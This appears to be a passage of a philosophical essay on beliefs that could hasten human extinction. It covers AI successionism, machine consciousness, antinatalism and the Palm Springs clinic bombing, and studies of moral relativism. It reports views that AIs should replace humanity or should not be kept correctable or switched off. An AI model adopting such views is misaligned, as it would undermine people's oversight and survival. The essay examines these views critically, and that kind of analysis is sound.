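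The two statements can be consistent. In 2017, Altman presented merging as the alternative to fading away, and someone who thinks a merged person is still a person can say that merging elevates people without replacing them. The disagreement is therefore over whether the person survives. If uploading copies a mind into a computer and the original dies, a world where everyone had uploaded would contain copies of people but no humans. The biological species would have ended, but whether anyone had died would depend on the copies. Nobody would have died if each copy is the same person as the original, while everyone would have died if the copies are not conscious.

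Other technologists want humanity to survive by changing. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes. He added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

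### The dispute over the word "successionism"

In Vox, Samuel defines AI successionists as people who think that artificial intelligence is our rightful heir. She writes that they think it is wrong to keep AIs down, or even to align them with human values, because they believe AIs could become our moral superiors. Shiller is an unusual successionist by this definition, because he wants people to design AIs with great care so that they are happy, loyal and kind.

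Samuel also found that successionists disagreed among themselves. Some guests at drinks after the New York symposium were transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve the human species and keep some version of it going. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with us and then control its own evolution, and said that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be all right if no humans survived, because the AIs had been trained on human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

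The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the term "AI successionism" misleads people. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) responds to Samuel and the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who had both written about successionists. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want "posthumans" to take over from our species. They want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, while successionists would be satisfied with AIs that have no evolutionary connection to us. Readers who hear only about successionists may suppose that everyone else in the industry wants our species to continue.

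Torres counts Altman among these others, along with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. The case against him rests on the prediction that posthumans would regard ordinary humans as useless and a waste of resources, and would not keep them for long.

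The prediction that coexistence would fail may be right, and Altman's remarks about two species in conflict support it. But someone who wants humans and posthumans to live side by side is taking a risk with everyone's lives, perhaps a reckless one, which is different from favouring extinction. The distinction matters in practice because evidence that coexistence would fail should change that person's mind, but not the mind of someone who is content for humans to disappear. Torres is right, though, that "successionism" is too narrow a word to cover everyone whose plans could end the human species.

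Some people think they can't prevent AI from succeeding humanity. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes a man building AI at a large company who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome, but was much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even such hopeful visions leave people little room to govern themselves. This man isn't a successionist, because humans under a benevolent AI would not be extinct, but he might not resist successionists very hard.

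*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the view may spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about, so people will be drawn to any ideology that presents replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This explains why someone might want successionism to be true, but it can't show that the view is false. Fear of death might equally explain why people want to believe that humanity is irreplaceable.

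Some AI industry leaders reject the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### Whether the machines would be conscious

Shiller supports his first premise by saying that engineers are already copying the functions of neurons with increasing success. If neurons control what we do, a machine with artificial neurons in the right arrangement should act as we do. We infer that animals have experiences like ours because they behave like us and similar processes produce that behavior, and he thinks we should reason the same way about machines. He admits it is debatable whether such machines would feel anything, and he calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know.

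The comparison with animals works poorly for systems that learn from human writing. An AI that has learned from billions of human sentences could describe pain convincingly whether or not it felt any, whereas a dog does not learn to yelp from descriptions of pain. The researcher who told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in AIs was relying on the fact that they learn from human writing, which also makes what they say weak evidence of a mind. Better evidence would have to come from how the systems work inside, but philosophers and scientists disagree about which internal processes produce consciousness.

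Leslie thought it was enough to point out this uncertainty, but that may not satisfy someone who accepts the total view. Suppose that the human future is worth 100, a future of conscious machines 1,000, and a future of unconscious machines nothing. Suppose also that the machines have a 20 per cent chance of being conscious, and that waiting a century for better evidence would reduce the value of a machine future by 10.

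| Choice | Machines would be conscious (20%) | Machines would not be conscious (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never replace humanity | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Replace humanity now | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Wait a century, then decide | 990 | 100 | 278 |

With these numbers, replacing humanity now has a higher expected value than never replacing it, even though it would probably destroy everything of value. Someone only 11 per cent confident that the machines would be conscious should take the gamble. Waiting is better, but only if this century's research settles whether they would be conscious. If Shiller's sceptic is right that we can never know, waiting achieves nothing, and replacing humanity now again has the higher expected value. People who find this gamble insane have a reason to doubt that they should maximise expected value when a mistake would be permanent.

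The machines might also be conscious and miserable. Shiller assumes that designers could choose the traits of artificial minds. But engineers train current AI systems on large amounts of data and then try to correct what they don't like, which gives them much less control than he assumes. A company would also want AIs that do useful work, whether or not the work makes them happy. He argues that humans should step aside only once we can create beings whose lives are significantly better than ours, so his argument would rule out most of the successors that anyone is likely to build.

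### The claims of the living and of humanity itself

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, told Jacobin that people like Page and Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future", and that he thought this should be a crime. Torres estimates that almost all of the 8.3 billion people alive don't want digital beings to take over. Torres cites no survey, but the estimate is very likely right.

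If a few companies replaced humanity against everyone else's wishes, they would wrong billions of people, however happy the machines were. Shiller agrees. The objection applies to the biologist's select group but not to Shiller's own proposal, which, like Hartmann's, would need nearly everyone's agreement.

People might agree more readily to artificial successors than to an empty world. Lenman hopes our successors will remember us and carry on our work, and artificial heirs might do this better than our great-grandchildren would. But they would not comfort people who want children of their own, and for those people the sacrifice Shiller proposes would not be comparatively small.

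Shiller thinks that our reluctance to be replaced by AI comes from bias. He compares attachment to our own species to attachment to our own sex or race, and Page makes the same point when he charges people with speciesism. But preferring one's own is not always prejudice. Parents who spend more on their own daughter than on a cleverer child next door don't believe that she is worth more. They would be wrong to harm the other child for her benefit, just as humans would be wrong to torture or enslave conscious machines. But as long as the machines don't exist, preferring human descendants harms no one.

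Samuel argues that value is "always value to someone", and that humans are valuable to humans. This is a good reply to Faggella's request that we judge ourselves from the standpoint of the cosmos. But conscious machines would also value things, including one another, so her principle doesn't favour humans once both exist. The principle also makes our survival depend on our continuing to care about surviving, which was Leslie's complaint about Hume.

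A stronger objection is that humanity may be valuable for its own sake, as Frick believes. Shiller says the one thing machines can't copy is our naturalness, and that it would be arbitrary to treat that as our main virtue. But a city that tore down its medieval cathedral to build a more beautiful one would lose something, even if nobody could name a feature the new building lacked. We can value a particular thing with a particular history without thinking it has the best qualities. This would be a weak reason to preserve humanity if most human lives were miserable, but Shiller doesn't claim they are.

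Shiller replied that a token number of humans would be enough to preserve whatever is valuable in the species. His reply assumes that humans and machines would compete for the Earth's resources, which is doubtful if machines could live in space, as Musk imagines. The Earth receives less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light, so machines that collected the rest could leave us the whole planet and give up almost nothing. In the earlier example, keeping the human future and creating the machines elsewhere would have an expected value of about 300, more than any of the three choices in the table. Even a supporter of the total view would then have very little reason to want humans gone. This arrangement would work only if the machines left us alone, and Altman in 2017 and Torres in 2026 both doubted that two such species could live together peacefully.

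## Whether such beliefs make extinction more likely

A belief makes extinction more likely only if it changes people's actions in ways that could affect the whole species. In 1996 Leslie could not point to any crime or policy that came from the doctrines on his list. There is more evidence now, and the clearest case involves violence.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Akil Davis, the head of the FBI's Los Angeles office, called the bombing "an intentional act of terrorism" and said investigators believed the man had deliberately targeted the clinic, according to TRT World's *One killed as bomb explodes near California reproductive health clinic*.

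PBS's *Authorities say suspect in California fertility clinic car bombing left behind 'anti-pro-life'* (2025) reported that the suspect left "anti-pro-life" writings that seemed to indicate antinatalist views. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the FBI also called the writings nihilistic. In the US Department of Justice's June 2025 press release *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, officials said that the California suspect's "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology" motivated the attack. They summarized this ideology as the belief that people should not be born without their consent and that non-existence is best.

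That summary blurs Benatar's distinction between never being born and dying. Luke Baumgartner, an extremism researcher at George Washington University, is more careful in *Killing for Nothing* (2025). He separates antinatalists and efilists from promortalists, whom he defines as people who think that sentient beings should die sooner rather than later, whether or not they want to. The attacker called himself a promortalist. Promortalism in this sense goes further than the pro-mortalism that philosophers discuss, which doesn't by itself permit anyone to kill.

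"Nihilistic" is also a doubtful label. Baumgartner cites the Canadian researcher Marc-André Argentino, who points out that efilists believe in a moral duty to end suffering, whereas nihilists think there are no moral duties. The attacker wanted to rid the planet of "the disease we call life", so he evidently thought something was very bad. This fits Kahane's argument that nihilism gives nobody a reason to kill.

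His beliefs probably explain why he chose a fertility clinic, since few people without an objection to birth would attack one. It is less clear whether they explain why he became violent at all. His writings linked to antinatalist forums and videos, but also to a transcript of videos by the man who carried out the Sandy Hook school shooting. Baumgartner compares the bombing to two recent school shootings whose perpetrators wanted to be counted among earlier killers. Someone fascinated by such killers might have attacked a school without any theory about suffering, and a single case can't show what this man would have done if he had never heard of antinatalism.

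Leslie's condition, that someone listen to philosophers, was met only indirectly. Baumgartner credits Benatar with pioneering antinatalist ethics, but the sources he lists from the attacker's writings are online forums and videos, not Benatar's books. Benatar had already told an interviewer in 2021 that he wanted nothing to do with the more fascist elements of the antinatalist movement. The attacker either never encountered Benatar's reasons for rejecting pro-mortalism or was not persuaded by them. Arguments that circulate this way easily lose their author's caveats, so a philosopher's own peacefulness is limited evidence that the doctrine is safe.

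Prosecutors also charged a 32-year-old man from Washington state with helping the attacker, and alleged that he shared the attacker's views. The accused man died in federal custody weeks later, according to Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody* (2025), so no jury tested the allegation. If it was true, a shared belief brought together two men who lived in different states, and the attack did not result purely from one person's despair.

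### From one attack to a threat to the species

An FBI official called the site of the fertility clinic bombing possibly the "largest bombing scene that we've had in Southern California", according to PBS's *FBI investigates explosion at California fertility clinic as an act of terrorism*. The attacker was the only person who died, on a day when some 360,000 babies were born around the world. The clinic said none of its staff were hurt and its eggs and embryos were undamaged.

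The attacker also tried to livestream the explosion, and Baumgartner describes the attack as a protest against the man's own existence. A protest needs an audience that survives it, but someone who seriously meant to end humanity would have no use for an audience and every reason to keep quiet until the attempt. The bombing is therefore good evidence that someone with such views may kill, but much weaker evidence that anyone is trying to kill everyone.

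The risk from people who would kill everyone if they could depends on how many there are and how likely each is to get a weapon capable of it. Suppose there are 1,000 of these people at any time, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of getting such a weapon. The risk is then one in a million per year, or about one in 10,000 per century. If better technology raised each person's chance to one in a million, the risk would be about 10 per cent per century, even if nobody's beliefs changed.

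These figures are invented, but they show why controlling the weapons matters more than refuting the belief. Halving the number of believers would halve the risk, whereas changing access to weapons could alter it a thousandfold. Controls would also stop people who wanted to kill everyone for religious or political reasons, or for no clear reason.

### Refusing to have children

Birth rates have fallen in many countries, but antinatalism need not be a major cause. People may have no children because they can't afford them, have no partner, are infertile, or prefer life without them, and none of these reasons implies that it is wrong to create a person. Others worry about the world their child would grow up in. That is closer to antinatalism, but it is a judgement about one child's prospects and could change if those prospects improved. A survey of childless adults could measure the influence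 of antinatalism only if it separated these reasons. Even then, some people who didn't want children might have adopted the antinatalist argument afterwards because it made their choice sound more principled.

Even if antinatalism became popular, evolution might work against it. Knutsson credits this argument to David Pearce's 2007 review of Benatar's book. It runs roughly like this:

1. People differ in how readily they accept reasons against having children, and parents pass on some of this difference through their genes or the way they raise their children.
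2. People who accept those reasons have fewer children, or none.
3. Each new generation therefore descends mostly from people who did not accept them.
4. Over time, people who are hard to persuade become more common.

Suppose that 99 per cent of today's 8 billion people belong to persuadable communities, where half of each generation decides against having children, and the other 1 per cent belong to resistant communities, where only one person in a hundred does. Suppose also that couples who have children have 2.2 on average, and that the children stay in their parents' community. The persuadable communities would shrink by 45 per cent in each generation, and the resistant ones would grow by about 9 per cent. After ten generations the persuadable group would have fallen from 7.9 billion to about 20 million, and the resistant group would have grown from 80 million to about 190 million. The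 total population would be far smaller than today's but growing again.

The argument assumes that children stay like their parents, but beliefs also spread between people who aren't related. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members are celibate, lasted for more than two centuries by recruiting outsiders and adopting children, although only a handful remain. If antinatalists could recruit equally well in every community, there would be no differences in resistance for selection to act on. That seems unlikely, because communities that value large families usually teach their children to resist outside ideas. The Amish, a traditionalist Christian group in North America, roughly double in number every twenty years.

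Selection gives no protection against the other dangers, because it takes many generations and a single generation could release an engineered virus, neglect an asteroid or hand over power to machines.

### Experiments on moral belief and behaviour

Leslie's worry about relativism can be tested on a small scale by making people think about whether morality is objective and then watching what they do. Young and Durwin (2012) did this in *Moral realism as moral motivation*. Durwin stopped 138 passers-by outside subway stations in Boston while raising money for a charity that helps poor children. He asked 46 whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong wherever a person comes from, a simple form of moral realism. He asked 45 whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our morals, so that no moral question has an absolute right answer. He asked the other 47 neither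 question. He then asked everyone for a donation.

People who had heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as those who had heard the antirealist question or neither question, and the latter two groups donated about equally often. Durwin knew the hypothesis and might unintentionally have been more persuasive with some people than with others, but the two researchers report finding the same basic pattern with canvassers who didn't know it.

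In a second experiment, Young and Durwin asked people online how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. The 191 people whose answers they analysed gave these results:

| Question asked first | Average amount | Would give something |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | $9.86 | 80% |
| Antirealist | $7.32 | 90% |
| About online studies | $6.17 | 90% |

Nobody actually gave any money. The realist question again produced the highest average, but it did not produce more donors, whereas in Boston the effect had been on the number of people who gave. If anything there were fewer donors this time, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

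The comparison with the neutral group matters most for Leslie's argument, because he feared that people who lose their belief in objective value will do less for others. In both experiments, people who had just heard the case against objective value gave about as much as people who had heard nothing about it. A reminder of objective morality did seem to increase giving.

In *Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior* (2013), Rai and Holyoak had some participants read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation and others an absolutist argument against it. Those who read the relativist argument were more likely to cheat in a raffle for a prize than either those who read the absolutist one or a control group. In a second experiment, people who read an absolutist definition of morality were less willing to commit petty theft than people who read a relativist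 one. The raffle result seems to support Leslie, but the relativist argument also defended tolerating a practice that most readers would consider cruel, and that alone might have made a little cheating seem less serious.

Other findings of this kind have not held up well. Young and Durwin cite a 2008 study, led by Nina Mazar, in which people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Nineteen laboratories repeated it with 4,674 people and couldn't reproduce the result, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*. Two other 2008 studies, by Vohs and Schooler, reported that people cheated more after reading that free will is an illusion. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, call these a key source of support for the view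 that doubts about free will undermine moral behaviour, and report several attempts to repeat them. Damien Crone and Neil Levy studied 921 people and found that belief in free will was unrelated to how morally they behaved, according to Neuroscience News' *Belief in Free Will Unrelated to Moral Behavior*. These studies didn't test belief in relativism, so they don't refute Rai and Holyoak, but they are a reason to be cautious about any small study in which reading a short text changes people's conduct.

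The Boston question also did not change anyone's beliefs. All but one of the participants agreed with whichever statement they heard, so most people evidently accept something in both. The question brought one of the two ideas to mind for a few minutes, whereas Leslie feared a lasting change of conviction across a whole society. Professional ethicists are a better test of settled beliefs. Young and Durwin mention researchers who have studied how ethicists with different theories of morality behave and who suggest that the theory may make no difference.

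Ordinary people may already be more relativist than Leslie assumed. Scientific American's *Is Moral Relativism Really a Problem?* describes research in which more than two thirds of responses were relativist when the people who disagreed came from different cultures. The researchers conclude that many Americans think moral truth depends on their own beliefs or their culture's, and they have found no cause for concern so far. If so, any harm relativism does is already part of how countries behave, rather than a new danger that might one day spread from universities. That harm would be very hard to measure, because there may be no thoroughly objectivist country to compare them with.

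### From small effects to neglect

Even if the experimental effects are real, they are only loosely relevant to human survival. Young and Durwin expected realism to improve behaviour only where the right action was fairly clear. Giving to poor children who are alive now is uncontroversially good, but paying to protect people who might live in a thousand years is more debatable. Governments also make most of the decisions that affect extinction, so a small change in many people's attitudes can matter a great deal, but only when a decision is already close. If relativism reduced public support for an asteroid defence programme from 52 to 47 per cent, the programme might not go ahead, whereas a fall from 65 to 60 per cent probably wouldn't stop it.

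Beliefs about future people are more directly relevant than beliefs about objectivity. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, people whose main cause was reducing extinction risk were far more likely than the public to find extinction uniquely bad. The belief may have led them to act, but people who join a cause also learn its arguments, so some may have acquired the belief afterwards.

Some philosophers, such as Knutsson, openly recommend giving survival less priority. If a large foundation took his advice, it might stop paying for work on pandemics or nuclear war. The effect would be smaller than it seems, however, because even a pandemic that didn't cause extinction would cause terrible suffering, which Knutsson's own priorities give reasons to prevent.

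### Successionism inside AI companies

A few successionists could have a large effect if they held the right positions in AI companies. The evidence that any do is mostly remarks, like the one a company researcher made to Samuel after Faggella's symposium. But people go to symposiums out of curiosity, and one researcher's opinion doesn't show what colleagues believe, let alone whether it affects what the company does.

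A decision that a company's ordinary motives don't explain would be better evidence of successionism's influence. Companies build more capable AI because they expect to make money and fear that a rival will get there first. Wang and Altman have both spoken against replacing people with AI, yet both work to build more powerful systems. If people would make the same decision whether or not they accept successionism, the decision is no evidence that it influenced them.

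Successionist belief would be more visible in decisions about control. A company that wanted AI to serve people would want to be able to correct its systems or switch them off, even at some cost. A convinced successionist might think such control wrong, as Sutton's comparison of AIs to children suggests. Someone investigating successionism's influence should therefore look for people who oppose these controls on principle, not merely because of the expense. An engineer who thinks human extinction would be acceptable might also be less careful without opposing any controls, which would be almost impossible to detect from outside.

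The best-known case of such a belief affecting a company is indirect. Musk has told interviewers that he helped found OpenAI partly because of his quarrel with Page over "speciesism". If that is right, successionism influenced the industry by alarming an opponent, who then helped start another company competing to build advanced AI.

A survey of AI researchers would be useful, but the overall share who are successionists could mislead, because some researchers have much more influence than others. If 2 per cent were successionists, this would matter far more if one of them ran a leading company than if all of them were junior and had no say over safety.

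### Objections to the category

Leslie's heading implies that humanity is worth preserving. A reader objected to the same assumption in a survey on human extinction that Torres asked philosophers to complete. According to Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, one statement in the survey was that extinction would more likely result from "a series of bad decisions and incompetent actions" than from a single event. The reader argued that someone who welcomed extinction might agree that it would take many decisions, but would call them the wisest that humanity could make.

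Which beliefs someone lists as dangerous therefore depends on what they want to protect. Someone who shared Knutsson's priorities could write a chapter with the same title about the belief that humanity must survive no matter what, because that belief might lead to a vast future full of suffering.

Calling an argument a hazard may also lead people to judge it by who might act on it instead of by whether it is sound. After the Palm Springs bombing, people could easily treat every antinatalist as a suspect, although Benatar argues only for having no children. If some of these arguments are partly right, for example about how much suffering people overlook, a society that discouraged them would take longer to learn that.

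The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright replied to Leslie in 1997. He wrote, in Knutsson's translation from Swedish, that he couldn't join Leslie in finding it "scandalous" that some philosophers feel unable to answer yes when asked whether it is good that humanity survives. Someone who can't say yes need not say no, because they may think the answer depends on how the future turns out, which nobody knows. One utilitarian who took Torres's survey chose "neither agree nor disagree" for many questions because answering would have required knowledge of the future that nobody has.

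Von Wright's point answers the accusation of scandal well, but it leaves open whether such hesitation is dangerous. Leslie could say that leaders who can't tell whether survival is good will not make sacrifices for it. But a doctor treats an injured stranger without first deciding whether the rest of the stranger's life will be good, and a government can protect its citizens from a pandemic without first deciding whether humanity's survival is good. Such hesitation would weaken only the case for measures that demand great sacrifices for benefits mostly in the distant future.

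The remaining objection is that beliefs in favour of survival can also be dangerous. Suppose a ruler thinks that 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that a rival country's research will kill everyone. He calculates an expected loss of 100 billion lives. A war to destroy the rival's laboratories might kill 2 billion people, so by this arithmetic he should start it. But if the war had a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity, starting it would make extinction more likely. He might never notice, since both percentages would be guesses and he would have a strong motive to favour guesses that supported his plan.

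The same certainty can be dangerous even without calculation. Young and Durwin found that a reminder of objective morality made people more generous, but they also cite researchers who suggest that moral realism motivates suicide bombings. Successionists often have larger hopes for the future than Leslie did, which is why some of them would accept the end of humanity.

Leslie could accept all this and add to his list. It already included threats associated with religions, and many of their believers also expect a glorious future. He could also add a rule that nobody may kill large numbers of people for the sake of those who might live later. But he called himself a total utilitarian, and a total utilitarian would have difficulty justifying that rule when breaking it really would save more lives.
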